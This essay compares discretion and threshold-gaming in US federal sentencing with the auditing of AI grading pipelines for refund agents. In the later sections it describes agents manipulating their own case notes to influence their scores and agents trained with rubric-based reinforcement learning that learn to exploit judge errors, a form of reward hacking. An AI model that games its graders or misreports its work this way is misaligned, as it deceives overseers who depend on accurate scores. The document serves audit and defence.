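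Starr and Rehavi (2013) argue in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* that the guidelines hardly increased prosecutors' discretion, which was already almost unlimited, but did increase their power, because the same choices now had more effect on the sentence. In a 1996 survey, about 75 percent of federal trial judges and chief probation officers said that prosecutors had more influence on the final sentence than anyone else. Guilty pleas rose from 87 percent of federal convictions to 97 percent by 2004.

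The Sentencing Commission had tried to prevent this by letting judges count conduct that the prosecutor never charged. Judges seldom used that power against a deal between the prosecution and defense, who also supplied most of the judges' information. In the same survey, 8 percent of judges said they looked behind plea agreements "somewhat or very frequently", and 25 percent said they never did.

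### Miethe's test in Minnesota

Miethe (1987), in *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices under Determinate Sentencing*, looked for displacement in Minnesota, where it should have been easy to find. The state's 1980 guidelines controlled both whether an offender went to prison and for how long, based only on the severity of the offence of conviction and the offender's criminal record. No statewide rules limited prosecutors.

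If discretion had moved, Miethe reasoned, prosecutors would strike more bargains. A defendant's sex, race, marital status and employment would also predict charges and bargains better than before. Both changes should be larger in the second year, once prosecutors had adapted. The study compared felons convicted in eight counties before and after the guidelines:

| | 1978 | May 1980 to Oct 1981 | Oct 1981 to Sept 1982 |
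|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 1,273 | 1,369 | 1,738 |
| Average severity of the main initial charge (1–10) | 3.84 | 4.05 | 3.97 |
| Prosecutor dismissed a charge (%) | 33 | 32 | 39 |
| Prosecutor reduced a charge (%) | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| Agreement about the sentence (%) | 56 | 41 | 47 |
| Any bargain (%) | 76 | 65 | 75 |

Bargaining did not increase overall. Miethe had expected agreements about the sentence to fall somewhat, since a prosecutor has little to offer when the guidelines already fix a prison term. For the most part, personal characteristics predicted prosecutors' decisions no better than before. The clearest exception was sex, where the gap in initial charges widened. With other recorded factors held constant, men's initial charges had been 0.8 points more severe than women's, and by 1982 they were 1.2 points more severe.

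This is decent evidence against a large, quick change in how Minnesota's prosecutors behaved. It is weaker evidence about their power, because a prosecutor who brings the same charges as before gains influence if judges can no longer offset them, and a study of charging patterns will not detect that. Miethe also had no comparison state and no data on people who were not convicted.

Later findings are mixed. Evidence from counties in Maryland and Washington State suggests that strict guidelines shift substantial discretion to prosecutors. According to Starr and Rehavi, mandatory sentencing in Ohio came with less racial disparity in charge bargaining and more in sentencing, the reverse of what the theory predicts. *Displaced Discretion* attributes the small number of tests to the scarcity of data on decisions before conviction.

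### Following cases from arrest to sentence

To measure what prosecutors contribute, researchers need records that begin before the prosecutor acts. *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (Rehavi and Starr, 2014) uses such records, linking files from the US Marshals Service, federal prosecutors, the courts and the Sentencing Commission. Its main sample contains 36,659 Black and white male citizens arrested between fiscal years 2006 and 2008 for violent, property, fraud, weapons or regulatory offences.

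The Black men's sentences averaged 65 months and the white men's 38, with no prison counted as zero. Rehavi and Starr then compared men whose cases looked similar when they entered the system, adding one group of facts at a time. The table gives the gap at the median as a difference in logarithms times 100, which is close to the percentage difference when the number is small.

| Facts held constant | Remaining gap |
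|---|---|
| Arrest offence, and whether the case involved several people | 34 |
| The same, plus criminal history | 13 |
| The same, plus age, education and court district | 9 |
| The same, plus whether the initial charges carried a mandatory minimum | 4 |

Most of the original difference therefore reflects the arrest offence and criminal history. A gap of 8 to 10 percent remains across most of the range of sentences, and charges with mandatory minimums account for at least half of it. Prosecutors brought such charges against 7.5 percent of the white men and an estimated 12.4 percent of comparable Black men.

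Prosecutors can often choose whether to bring these charges. If police find a gun in the car a man took to a burglary, the prosecutor can charge the burglary alone or include a firearms offence that adds five years to the sentence. Some prosecutors call the lenient option "swallowing the gun".

Mandatory minimums may account for more than half of the gap. Rehavi and Starr assumed that no minimum applied whenever a charge record was ambiguous, and a check on final charges suggested that they missed about half of the minimums this way. When they used the Commission's more reliable record of minimums at sentencing, the gap shrank to 3 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

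These findings do not prove that prosecutors discriminated, because an arrest record describes a crime only roughly and facts missing from the data may justify some of the charges. The main sample also leaves out drug cases, because the records of initial charges do not give drug quantities. When Rehavi and Starr added drug and child pornography cases, the gap was 11 to 13 percent, and it fell to 4 to 7 percent after they accounted for mandatory minimums at sentencing. The method also cannot detect bias in how police record offences. If officers record a more serious offence for a Black man than for a white man who did the same thing, the method treats the two as having committed different crimes.

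### How a control variable can hide a disparity

Most earlier studies started at the end of the process, with the sentence, and tested whether Black defendants received harsher sentences, relative to their guideline ranges, than white defendants. This method can conceal much of the disparity, even though it seems to compare similar cases.

Suppose police arrest two men for the same burglary, each with a gun in his car. The prosecutor charges one of them with the firearms offence, which raises his minimum sentence by 60 months. The judge gives both men the lowest sentence available. Relative to the range, the judge treated them identically, and yet one will spend five more years in prison. In general,

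gap in sentences = gap in ranges + gap in sentences relative to the ranges

Here the equation is 60 = 60 + 0. A study that holds the range constant measures only the last term, which is zero. In *On Estimating Disparity and Inferring Causation*, Starr and Rehavi (2013) call a variable like the range a "bad control", the statistical term for one that is itself an outcome of the process under study.

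The last term can even have the wrong sign. If prosecutors had been harsher on white defendants and raised their sentencing ranges by 20 percent, judges who gave Black defendants sentences 20 percent longer relative to the range would restore equality. A study that held the range constant would still report a 20 percent disparity against Black defendants.

### Did the racial gap grow after *Booker*?

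The Sentencing Commission used such controls in its best-known findings on race. It held constant the bottom of the guideline range, any mandatory minimum, whether the judge departed from the range, the broad type of crime and several personal characteristics. Schmitt, Reedt and Blackwell (2013), in *Why Judges Matter at Sentencing*, who did this work at the Commission, give the results for Black men compared with white men:

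| Period | Black men's sentences longer by (%) |
|---|---|
| Oct 1998 to Apr 2003, guidelines binding | 11.2 |
| May 2003 to Jan 2005, guidelines binding and departures harder | 5.5 |
| Jan 2005 to Dec 2007, after *Booker* | 15.2 |
| Dec 2007 to Sept 2011, after *Gall* and *Kimbrough* | 19.5 |

The Commission's first report, in 2010, had data only to September 2009 and put the last figure at 23.3 percent, up from 5.5 percent. That starting point makes the rise look steeper, because the gap had been 11.2 percent in the earlier years of binding guidelines. The rise looked like an alarming result of giving judges more freedom, and the Commission proposed new limits on them.

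Starr and Rehavi studied the same years but followed cases from arrest onwards. They used 119,977 cases, this time including drug offences, to estimate the trend in the gap under three sets of controls, all of which included criminal history, district, age and education.

| Main facts held constant | Gap in May 2003 (months) | Gap in Sept 2009 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest offence | 12.7 | 10.6 |
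| Final offence level and mandatory minimum | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| The same, plus whether the judge departed | 0.9 | 4.2 |

The gap grew significantly with controls like the Commission's, but not when measured from arrest, where it appeared to fall by 2.1 months, a change small enough to be chance. The equation above shows how both results can be true. Over these years, the racial gap in final offence levels shrank by almost one level, equivalent to about five months of prison. The ranges therefore moved closer together while sentences relative to the range grew further apart, which Starr and Rehavi call a "changing yardstick".

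To test whether *Booker* itself caused any change, Starr and Rehavi looked for a sudden break in the trend when the Court ruled. Departures from the guidelines jumped immediately, but the racial gap in sentences did not. Prosecutors brought more mandatory-minimum charges against Black defendants just after the ruling, though the increase lasted only about a month.

### The Commission staff's reply

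Schmitt and colleagues answered that the guideline range is a better measure of a crime than an arrest code. A judge sets the range after hearing both sides, and it accounts for facts that emerge after the arrest. A small fraud and a large one can share an arrest code, as can a gang's leader and its newest member. In federal cases, agents often wait for a prosecutor's approval before arresting anyone, so the arrest may already reflect the prosecutor's choices.

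They also objected to the data. Starr and Rehavi could match only 68 percent of cases across the four agencies, and the unmatched cases may differ from the rest. The main sample in the charging study covered less than a fifth of the offenders convicted in the period. It left out drug offences, which account for more than three quarters of the cases with a mandatory minimum. Almost half of the offenders convicted of a crime with a mandatory minimum avoid the minimum by the time of sentencing, often by helping prosecutors.

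These problems seriously limit what we can conclude from the charging study about federal courts as a whole. The complaint about drug cases doesn't apply to the *Booker* study, which included them. Differences that arrest codes miss also matter less in the *Booker* study, because it tests for a sudden change and so needs only that those differences did not change suddenly in January 2005.

The staff also argued that judges took years to absorb *Booker*, so a test for a sudden break would miss its effect. They reran their model on six-month periods and found no significant racial gap just before *Blakely* (the 2004 ruling on state guidelines), a sizeable gap between *Blakely* and *Booker*, and a larger one afterwards. They suggested that *Booker*'s effect may have begun with *Blakely*. Starr and Rehavi replied that the guidelines still bound every federal judge until *Booker*, and that departures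 did not rise before then, so greater freedom for judges could not explain a gap that opened earlier. They also repeated their test for a sudden break with controls like the Commission's, and found no increase in any of the four versions.

Starr and Rehavi have the stronger case on measurement. A test of whether similar conduct leads to similar punishment should include the effects of charging and fact-finding. The Commission itself had warned in 2004 that looking at the final decision alone gives only a narrow kind of uniformity. Its figures do show that Black men's sentences rose relative to their guideline ranges, but not that the whole gap grew.

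*Booker*'s long-term effect on racial disparities remains uncertain, because a test for sudden breaks would miss a slow change in judges' behaviour, and researchers again have no comparison group. *Free at Last* describes the research as mixed, with one study finding larger racial disparities after the later Supreme Court rulings. The dispute continued in 2018, when a Federal Defender fact sheet called a third Commission report flawed. Yang found that differences between judges doubled, but the racial gap could still have been stable, because harsh and lenient judges can move apart without changing the average sentence for either racial group.

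### An even-handed grader behind an uneven filter

An auditor of automated graders can easily repeat the Commission's mistake. Suppose the shop now runs two refund agents, one for clothing and one for electronics. Each handles 1,000 conversations in a month and seriously breaks the refund policy in 100 of them. A filter picks transcripts for grading if they contain words such as "broken", which electronics customers use more often.

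| | Clothing agent | Electronics agent |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sent to the grader | 100 | 200 |
| Penalised | 50 | 100 |
| Penalised, as a share of graded transcripts | 50% | 50% |
| Penalised, as a share of all transcripts | 5% | 10% |

The electronics agent is penalised twice as often as the other agent for the same amount of misconduct, but an auditor who studies only graded transcripts sees a penalty rate of 50 percent for both and reports no disparity. Looking only at graded transcripts hides the disparity, as controlling for the guideline range did in the sentencing studies.

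The table does not establish that the grader is fair, either. Two quite different faults could produce these numbers:

| | Breaches sent to the grader | Correct penalties | Wrong penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the filter: clothing | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Fault in the filter: electronics | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Fault in the filter and the grader: clothing | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Fault in the filter and the grader: electronics | 50 | 50 | 50 |

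In the first case, the grader makes no mistakes, but the filter misses half of the clothing agent's breaches. In the second, the filter misses half of both agents' breaches and sends the grader 150 harmless electronics transcripts, and the grader penalises 50 of them. Retraining the grader would help only in the second case. The penalty rates are the same in both cases, so the auditor can tell the cases apart only by checking what happened in the conversations, including the ungraded ones.

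### Where choice goes when the rubric binds the judge

Five other parts of the pipeline can influence a score when the judge model has little freedom. Experiments have shown that three of them do. The argument for the other two is based on the courts' experience and on arithmetic like that above. But nobody has shown that people start using any of these choices differently once a rubric binds the judge, which is what Miethe looked for among prosecutors.

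Many developers now have a language model write the grading rubric, and how it does so can matter more than the choice of judge. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B, both from 2024, each wrote rubrics and used their own to pick the better answer in each pair.

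| How the model produced the rubric | GPT-4o correct (%) | Llama correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 57.4 |
| From the question alone | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| From the question and sample answers | 66.8 | 56.0 |
| Repeated splitting and filtering, equal weights | 70.0 | 61.1 |
| The same, with weights chosen by the model | 72.4 | 63.5 |
| The same, with less weight on overlapping criteria | 73.3 | 64.8 |

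GPT-4o's accuracy ranged over 30 points although the judge never changed. Using rubrics that the models wrote without seeing any answers was worse than using no rubric.

In the best method, a model first drafts criteria from the question and eight sample answers. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most answers meet does little to distinguish them. It drops criteria that duplicate others and any on which a weak model's answer scores higher than a strong model's. The process stops once the model has rejected more than 15 proposals.

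The rule about weak and strong models shows how discretion can move to another stage. It assumes that the stronger model's answers are better, which is sensible for mathematics but less so for refunds. If the stronger model tends to refuse doubtful claims, the method could discard a criterion that protects customers from wrongful refusals, and the finished rubric would not show that it had been discarded.

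GPT-4o's accuracy varied by 3.3 points, or about 12 of the 350 pairs, across the three ways of setting weights, with the rest of the method unchanged. That difference could be due to chance, although the three ways ranked in the same order with Llama. Like the earlier comparison of formulas, this suggests that weights usually matter less than the criteria. But weights can still decide a case close to a threshold, such as the score at which the shop suspends an agent.

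A manager who cannot change a binding rubric can still change the result by picking a different judge model. The earlier test with 931 criteria showed how far a score can move when only the judge model changes. The two models in Shen and colleagues' last row differ by 8.5 points, but each wrote its own rubrics, so the judge alone may not explain the difference.

**Case selection.** The federal charging data make it plausible that selection matters a great deal, and the example of the two refund agents shows how it could. There are no direct measurements of how selection filters affect graders' results. The effect will vary by filter, so the shop has to measure the effect of its own filters.

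Long transcripts are expensive to grade, so a designer may have another model shorten them first. Suppose the shop has added the earlier definition of a fault report to its rubric. The judge then gives 0 if the summary of the headphones transcript reads "customer said the headphones did not work", but 2 if it reads "customer was dissatisfied with the headphones". The clearer definition has unintentionally moved the decision from the judge to the summariser. This is an inference from how sentencing judges treat facts agreed in plea bargains, and it is easy to test by grading the same transcripts with and without the summary.

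### Auditing the pipeline from end to end

An end-to-end audit starts with conduct, before anyone has selected it, and finishes with the consequence. For the shop it could have six steps.

1. Log every conversation, including those that the filter ignores. For each one, record the filter's decision, the summary, the versions of the rubric and weights, the judge model, its verdicts, any override, the penalty and any appeal. Without a common identifier for each conversation, the shop would face the same matching problem as Starr and Rehavi, who lost almost a third of their cases.

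2. Have experts label a random sample from the full transcripts, without seeing the filter's decision, the summary or the score. The sample must include ungraded conversations. Suppose they read 300 of the clothing agent's 900 ungraded transcripts and find 17 serious breaches. The filter has then missed about 51, with a margin of error of roughly 20 either way. If they read 300 of the electronics agent's 800 and find none, as many as six could still be there.

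3. Compare final consequences between conversations with the same expert label. This gives the total disparity, and the shop should report it first. Holding the score, the summary or the filter's decision constant at this point would hide whatever those stages contributed. The labels need checking too, since they have the same role as the arrest codes and could be wrong more often for one agent than for the other.

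4. Divide the total by stage. The share of breaches that end in a penalty is the share that the filter selects multiplied by the share of those that the grader penalises. If the fault lies only in the filter, this is 50% × 100% for clothing and 100% × 100% for electronics, so the whole difference comes from selection. The shop should do the same calculation for harmless conversations, where a penalty is always a mistake.

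5. Change one stage at a time and run the same conversations again. The shop can replace the filter with random selection, give the judge the full transcript, have a second author write the rubric, equalise the weights or swap the judge model. For each change, it should count how many penalties appear or disappear, separately for each agent. Two stages may cancel each other out, as when a lenient summariser feeds a harsh judge, so the largest changes also need testing in combination.

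6. Repeat the audit whenever the rubric becomes more binding. Running the old and new versions on the same conversations shows the immediate effect, but not how people respond to it. A manager who can no longer excuse a breach at the scoring stage may start adjusting the filter instead. The shop should therefore check after a few months who has edited the filter, the summariser's instructions and the weights, and whether those edits changed which breaches end in a penalty.

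## Protecting cut-offs and the facts behind them

An audit of who edits the filter, the summariser and the weights will miss people who change the facts instead. Under the refund rubric, a wrong refund of $100 scores 2, but one of $101 scores 3, and the shop then suspends the agent's power to pay refunds. Anyone who wants to avoid or cause a suspension therefore has a strong reason to change the recorded amount, even by a dollar.

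People are most tempted to game a sharp threshold when the fact it depends on is easy to adjust. They can argue about whether a delivery charge counts towards the refund, but they can't do much about the date on a courier's receipt. In sentencing, the weight of drugs is often an estimate, and a few grams can add years to a sentence. Drug cases are therefore a good place to test whether people adjust facts to reach a threshold.

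### When the crack threshold moved to 280 grams

A mandatory minimum for drug trafficking depends on the total weight the defendant is held responsible for, which can be far more than the police seized. Prosecutors can add amounts described by informants, or count a whole group's sales against each member of a conspiracy. *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing* (Tuttle, 2025) examines whether prosecutors use this discretion to raise cases to the weight that triggers a mandatory minimum.

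A cluster of cases at a threshold proves little by itself. For years the ten-year minimum for crack cocaine began at 50 grams, and people buy, sell and estimate drugs in round amounts anyway. In 2010 Congress raised the threshold to 280 grams to narrow the gap between crack and powder sentences. Hardly any cases had involved 280–290 grams before then, so a new cluster there would be hard to explain by habit. Tuttle compared 41,253 crack cases from 1999–2010 with 9,020 from 2011–15:

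| Weight recorded at sentencing | Share of cases before (%) | Change afterwards (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 g | 7.1 | −0.5 |
| 60–100 g | 12.4 | −0.8 |
| 100–280 g | 19.0 | −1.3 |
| 280–290 g | 0.5 | +3.3 |
| 290–470 g | 4.4 | +0.4 |

The falls in the share of cases between 50 and 280 grams add up to 2.7 percentage points, about 80 percent of the rise at 280–290 grams, although the margin of error runs from 48 to 114 percent. The share above 290 grams did not fall. This suggests that most of the extra cases came from below the threshold and that prosecutors were raising weights to reach it. If they had been lowering weights as a favour to defendants, the share above 290 grams would have fallen.

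The increase was 3.4 points for Black and Hispanic defendants and 1.4 points for white defendants. Only 544 of the later defendants were white, so Tuttle checked whether chance could produce the difference. He ran 500 simulations that gave white defendants the same underlying rates as the others, and only six produced a gap as large as the real one.

Before 2010, when prosecutors gained much less by moving a case within the range from 60 to 280 grams, the recorded weights in that range were almost identical for Black and Hispanic defendants and for other defendants. This is evidence against the possibility that Black and Hispanic defendants simply dealt in larger amounts.

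After 2010, sentences averaged 9.6 years for defendants with 270–280 grams of crack, just below the cut-off, and 11.4 years for those with 280–290 grams. The new law still shortened crack sentences by about 1.3 years on average, but it would have shortened them more without the bunching.

### Why the study points to prosecutors

Offenders, police and prosecutors could each have produced the cluster at 280 grams, so Tuttle looked for it at each stage of a case. Surveys and seizure records showed no rise after 2010 in the amounts that Black and Hispanic people used, sold or were caught with. The seizure records also had no cluster at 280 grams, which makes it unlikely that police were steering investigations towards the threshold. It also does not appear that local police in Florida sent more of their large cases to federal court, because the share of large cases in state records did not change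 while clustering increased in the federal courts there.

The cluster does appear in federal prosecutors' case files, which identify the lead prosecutor, so Tuttle could see how many prosecutors were involved. Among those with at least ten drug cases after 2010, about 30 percent had an unusually high share of cases at 280–290 grams. This is a weak test, because one such case was enough to put most prosecutors in this group. Two methods that allow for chance gave similar results, one of 22–27 percent and the other of about 30 percent.

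Prosecutors who had bunched cases at the old 50-gram threshold also tended to bunch them at 280 grams, and those who moved to another district continued to do so there. Their new colleagues then began to bunch more cases. Judges with many cases at 280 grams showed no such consistency across thresholds.

The study cannot show that any particular weight was false. Some defendants may really have dealt in far more than 280 grams, and the prosecutor recorded only as much as the minimum required. Tuttle replies that such cases would previously have been recorded at 50 grams, and that the number of cases there fell too little to account for the new cluster. Federal cases are also not randomly assigned to prosecutors, but the prosecutors who bunched cases did not generally seem to have more complex ones.

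The cause of the racial gap is even less certain. The gap remained when Tuttle compared defendants of similar age, with similar education, or from states with similar gang activity. It was larger in states where people searched Google more often for a racial slur, and Tuttle treats this as suggestive evidence of prejudice. But we can learn little about a state's prosecutors from a measure of attitudes across the whole state.

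### Stronger proof after *Alleyne*

Until 2013, a judge decided the drug weight at sentencing and only had to find it more likely than not. On 17 June that year, the Supreme Court ruled in *Alleyne v. United States* that a jury must find any fact that raises a mandatory minimum proved beyond reasonable doubt. Most defendants plead guilty, but the ruling still strengthened their position in plea negotiations. If the evidence made 280 grams 60 percent likely, a prosecutor could expect to persuade a judge under the old standard, but under the new one the defendant could credibly threaten to go to trial.

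In the prosecutors' files, the share of cases at 280–290 grams fell from 9.1 percent in 2011–13 to 6.8 percent in 2014–16. (Both figures are higher than those at sentencing, probably because many of the files have no drug weight and drop out of the calculation.)

The ruling may not explain the whole fall. In August 2013 the Attorney General told prosecutors to stop charging threshold quantities against some non-violent defendants with short criminal records. More than two thirds of the defendants in the cluster had records too long to benefit. Tuttle also compared cases that arrived up to 130 days before and after the ruling, using the same dates in other years as a control. The share at 280–290 grams dropped by about 15 percentage points, with a standard error of 9. Within 60 days of the ruling, before the new instructions had most of their effect, the drop was 13 points, with a standard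 error of 12.

These estimates all point in the same direction but are too imprecise to show how large the effect was. They make it plausible that stronger proof reduced the bunching, though the bunching continued.

### Bargaining over facts

The prosecutors in Tuttle's study seem to have raised a fact to reach a threshold. Prosecutors also lower facts in return for a guilty plea, which lawyers call fact bargaining. Schulhofer and Nagel (1989), in *Negotiated Pleas Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, studied it through interviews in four districts during the guidelines' first fifteen months. (Nagel was a member of the Sentencing Commission.)

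In one of their cases, the defendants told an undercover agent that they were going to steal "six bricks" of cocaine from a car. The car contained six kilograms, but the defendants said they had expected six pounds, or about 2.7 kilograms. The prosecutor accepted this story to secure the plea, and admitted that six kilograms would have been easy to prove at trial. Using the smaller amount removed the mandatory minimum and lowered the offence by four levels.

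The U.S. Sentencing Commission had foreseen the problem. Its *Primer Relevant Conduct* (2026) describes the "relevant conduct" rule as a balance between punishing only the crime of conviction and punishing whatever the offender actually did. The conviction determines which guideline applies, and the judge then counts related conduct even if it was not part of the conviction. Someone who faces five counts of fraud and pleads guilty to two can still get a sentence based on the total loss from all five.

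The rule has gaps. If a prosecutor drops one of several bank robberies, the money from that robbery no longer counts. The U.S. Sentencing Commission has since excluded most conduct for which the defendant was acquitted in federal court.

A judge can only count conduct that somebody reports. Probation officers were supposed to investigate independently, but they relied heavily on a written account from the prosecutor. Before the guidelines, these accounts described the crime in lurid detail. Afterwards, probation officers in some districts noticed that the accounts had become short and careful, and left out anything that might raise the offence level and upset a plea deal.

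Officers often found the missing facts anyway, such as a gun mentioned elsewhere in the file. The defence would then object, and the prosecutor would answer with something like "Your Honor what we can prove is". Judges hesitated to find a fact that both sides denied. One officer felt like "the lone voice in the wilderness". In another district, some judges told officers to leave out drug quantities beyond those in the conviction.

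Schulhofer and Nagel concluded in 1989 that most guilty pleas complied with the guidelines but a "significant minority" did not, though they declined to give a figure. In 1997, after more fieldwork, they estimated that people circumvented the guidelines in 20–35 percent of cases (Lynch, 2019, *Booker Circumvention?*). Circumvention was more common where the guideline sentence was far from what local courts had previously considered normal. So when people keep working around a cut-off, whoever set it should consider whether it is in the wrong place, as well as how to stop them.

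### Making a cut-off harder to exploit

The refund agent supplies much of the evidence about its own conduct. If it writes "customer reported a fault" in its case notes, and the judge model reads the notes instead of the conversation, the agent in effect decides its own score. Its developers can also influence the outcome by choosing what it records, and a reviewer who dislikes suspensions can resolve every doubt in the agent's favour. Training can unintentionally teach an agent to exploit such weaknesses.

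One remedy is to make the consequence change gradually. Suppose the shop gives each conversation a compliance score from 0 to 100 and sets the agent's refund limit from its monthly average. With a pass mark of 70, a single point can change the limit from $0 to $100. If the limit instead rises steadily from $0 at 60 to $100 at 80, one more point adds at most $5.

Sentencing offers some support for using a gradual scale instead of a sharp cut-off. Tuttle found no bunching at the smaller weight steps in the guidelines, where crossing a line typically matters less than at a mandatory minimum. But those guidelines were advisory by then, so the size of the step may not be the reason. A gradual scale also makes small adjustments harder for an auditor to detect, because they become slightly worthwhile everywhere and no longer pile up in one place.

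Some decisions need a sharp line, such as whether a refund requires human approval. The shop can at least make the refund amount hard to manipulate, for example by counting everything the customer receives for one order, including vouchers and later payments. The agent then gains nothing by splitting a $150 refund in two.

The judge should also get its facts from records that the agent cannot edit, such as the payment log and the courier's delivery data. The shop can keep the agent's notes in the file, labeled as the agent's account. The probation officers' experience suggests that, besides having access to independent records, somebody also has to act when those records conflict with the agent's account. If the notes and the courier's data give different delivery dates, a person outside the agent's team should decide which is right and record why.

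For facts that trigger a suspension, the shop could follow *Alleyne* and require stronger proof, such as two independent records or confirmation by a person. Some real breaches will then get a lower score because the proof falls short of that standard. The shop should estimate how many before adopting it, since a missed lie may do more harm than an unnecessary suspension.

### Scoring that must cite evidence

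A grader can invent or distort facts too. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents Rulers, a three-stage system that makes a judge model support its decisions with evidence from the text.

First, a language model turns the written rubric into a checklist that describes each score and sets rules for what counts as evidence. The system then locks the checklist and stores its hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone edits a word. The same checklist applies to every item in the task, so nobody can reinterpret the criteria for a particular case without leaving a trace.

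Next, the judge marks each checklist entry 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and cites evidence. If an entry calls for a quotation, a program checks that the quoted words appear in the text. The system adds the marks for each quality and divides by the maximum possible total, so marks of 2, 1 and 0 on three entries give 3/6, or 0.5.

The last stage converts these results to the scale that human graders use. It learns the conversion from 200 human-scored examples and adjusts the results so that each score is about as common as it is among the human graders.

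Hong and colleagues tested the system on four datasets with four models from 2024. They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and penalises large disagreements most. Rulers did best in 14 of the 16 combinations. That comparison flatters it, because the rival methods had no conversion to the human scale. The next table gives them one, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge throughout:

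| Dataset | One overall score | Ordinary checklist | Rulers | Rulers without evidence | Rulers without locking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Summaries | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| English learners' essays | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Text written from data | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Rulers clearly leads on both kinds of essay, but its lead on the other two datasets is small enough to be due to chance. Removing the evidence requirement lowered agreement by only 0.02 to 0.05, which is also close to the margin of error. The better reason to require evidence is that a reviewer can check a quotation in seconds, but would have to grade the whole text again to check an unsupported score.

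Checking a quotation proves only that the words are in the text. Unlike an essay, where the words themselves are being graded, a refund agent's notes are claims about events. A quotation of "Customer reported a fault" would pass the check even if the customer had reported no fault. The shop therefore needs to specify which records the judge may quote for each fact. It also needs another way to check for omissions, since no quotation can show that the agent never asked for a receipt.

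If the human graders had been raising borderline work to a pass, the conversion to human scores would teach Rulers to produce the same surplus of narrow passes. The shop should therefore collect its examples from graders who do not know the pass mark. Hong and colleagues note that a vague rubric can stay vague after the system locks it, and they warn that a transparent, standardised grader may be easier to game.

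### A bunching test

The shop can check its own cut-offs for manipulation as Tuttle did. Suppose a conversation needs a compliance score of 70 to pass, and human reviewers can correct the judge's verdicts before the score becomes final. The shop counts one month's final scores around 70 and compares the count with what it would expect if the pass mark had no influence. The best estimate of the expected count comes from a month before the pass mark existed, adjusted for any change in the number of conversations.

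| Score | Expected | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62–63 | 46 | 47 | +1 |
| 64–65 | 45 | 34 | −11 |
| 66–67 | 43 | 22 | −21 |
| 68–69 | 42 | 19 | −23 |
| 70–71 | 40 | 95 | +55 |
| 72–73 | 38 | 37 | −1 |

There are 55 more scores than expected just above the pass mark and 55 fewer in the three rows just below it. The shop would see this pattern if somebody were raising near misses to a pass. If the shortfall had been at 72–75 instead, it would be more likely that somebody was marking good conversations down.

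Chance is not a plausible explanation. A count with an expected value of 40 has a standard deviation of about √40, or 6.3, so it will usually fall between 27 and 53. The expected value is also uncertain. If it comes from a single earlier month with 40 such scores, the standard error of the difference is √(95 + 40), or about 12, and the difference of 55 is nearly five times that.

Several innocent causes could produce the same pattern, and the shop should exclude them before it accuses anyone:

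| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| Graders like round numbers | Look for similar clusters at 60 and 80, and at 70 before it became the pass mark |
| The scoring formula makes some totals more common | List the totals that the weights can produce, and check whether the formula has changed |
| The shop grades near misses again but leaves narrow passes alone | Repeat the test with first scores only |
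| Reviewers correct real errors, but look only at near misses | Have experts rescore conversations from both sides of the line without knowing the pass mark |
| The agent's work improved just enough to pass | Have the same experts compare the new narrow passes with earlier near misses |

The third and fourth causes involve no dishonesty, but they still bias the results. When scores vary from run to run, grading only the failures again will turn some of them into passes by luck. The shop should regrade on both sides of the cut-off or on neither.

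Refund amounts need a similar test at the $100 approval limit. The most common innocent cause of a cluster just below $100 is that shops price many goods at $99.99, so the refunds may only reflect what customers bought. Comparing the refunds with the prices of the returned goods would show whether this explains the cluster.

If the cluster of scores remains after these checks, the shop can look for the stage where it first appears. A cluster that appears only in the final scores suggests that the reviewers' corrections caused it, while one already present in the judge's first verdicts suggests a problem with the judge or the evidence it received. The shop can also move the pass mark to 73 and see whether the cluster moves with it, as the crack cases did when the threshold changed. A preference for round numbers would not produce a new cluster at 73.

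The test estimates that about 55 of the 95 conversations would normally have scored elsewhere, but it does not identify which ones. It is also weak evidence about a reviewer who handled only a few of them. Tuttle did not accuse any individual prosecutor, because each had few cases and the records left out much of what the prosecutor knew. Before the shop acts against a reviewer, someone should check that reviewer's corrections against the original conversations.

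## Training a model against a rubric

The checks so far look for faults in the judge model, the filter or the people who correct scores, and they assume the refund agent stays the same. Once the shop trains the agent on the judge's scores, the agent can learn to exploit any mistake in the judge or the rubric.

### How marks on a rubric become a reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning repeats a short cycle. In a common version called GRPO, it runs like this:

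1. The model under training writes several answers to the same request.
2. A judge model marks every criterion 1 (met) or 0 (not met) for each answer.
3. A formula combines the marks into one reward per answer.
4. The training program compares each answer with the rest of its group and calculates its "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
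5. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

A positive criterion describes something the answer should do, and a negative one describes something it should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine them with this formula:

reward = (sum of w × g over positive criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over negative criteria) / (sum of |w| over all criteria)

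Here w is a criterion's weight and g is the judge's mark. The reward always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the shop trains its agent on four criteria. Deciding correctly has a weight of 3, checking the receipt 2, explaining the decision 1, and misleading the customer −2. A reply that decides correctly and explains itself, but skips the receipt and misleads the customer, scores (3 + 1 + 0) / 8, or 0.5. Without the misleading statement it would score (3 + 1 + 2) / 8, or 0.75. A reply that does nothing scores 0.25 because it doesn't mislead the customer. This credit does no harm in training, because every reply is compared with its own group. If four replies score 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, their advantages are about +1.2, 0, 0 and −1.2.

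### Judge errors that grow during training

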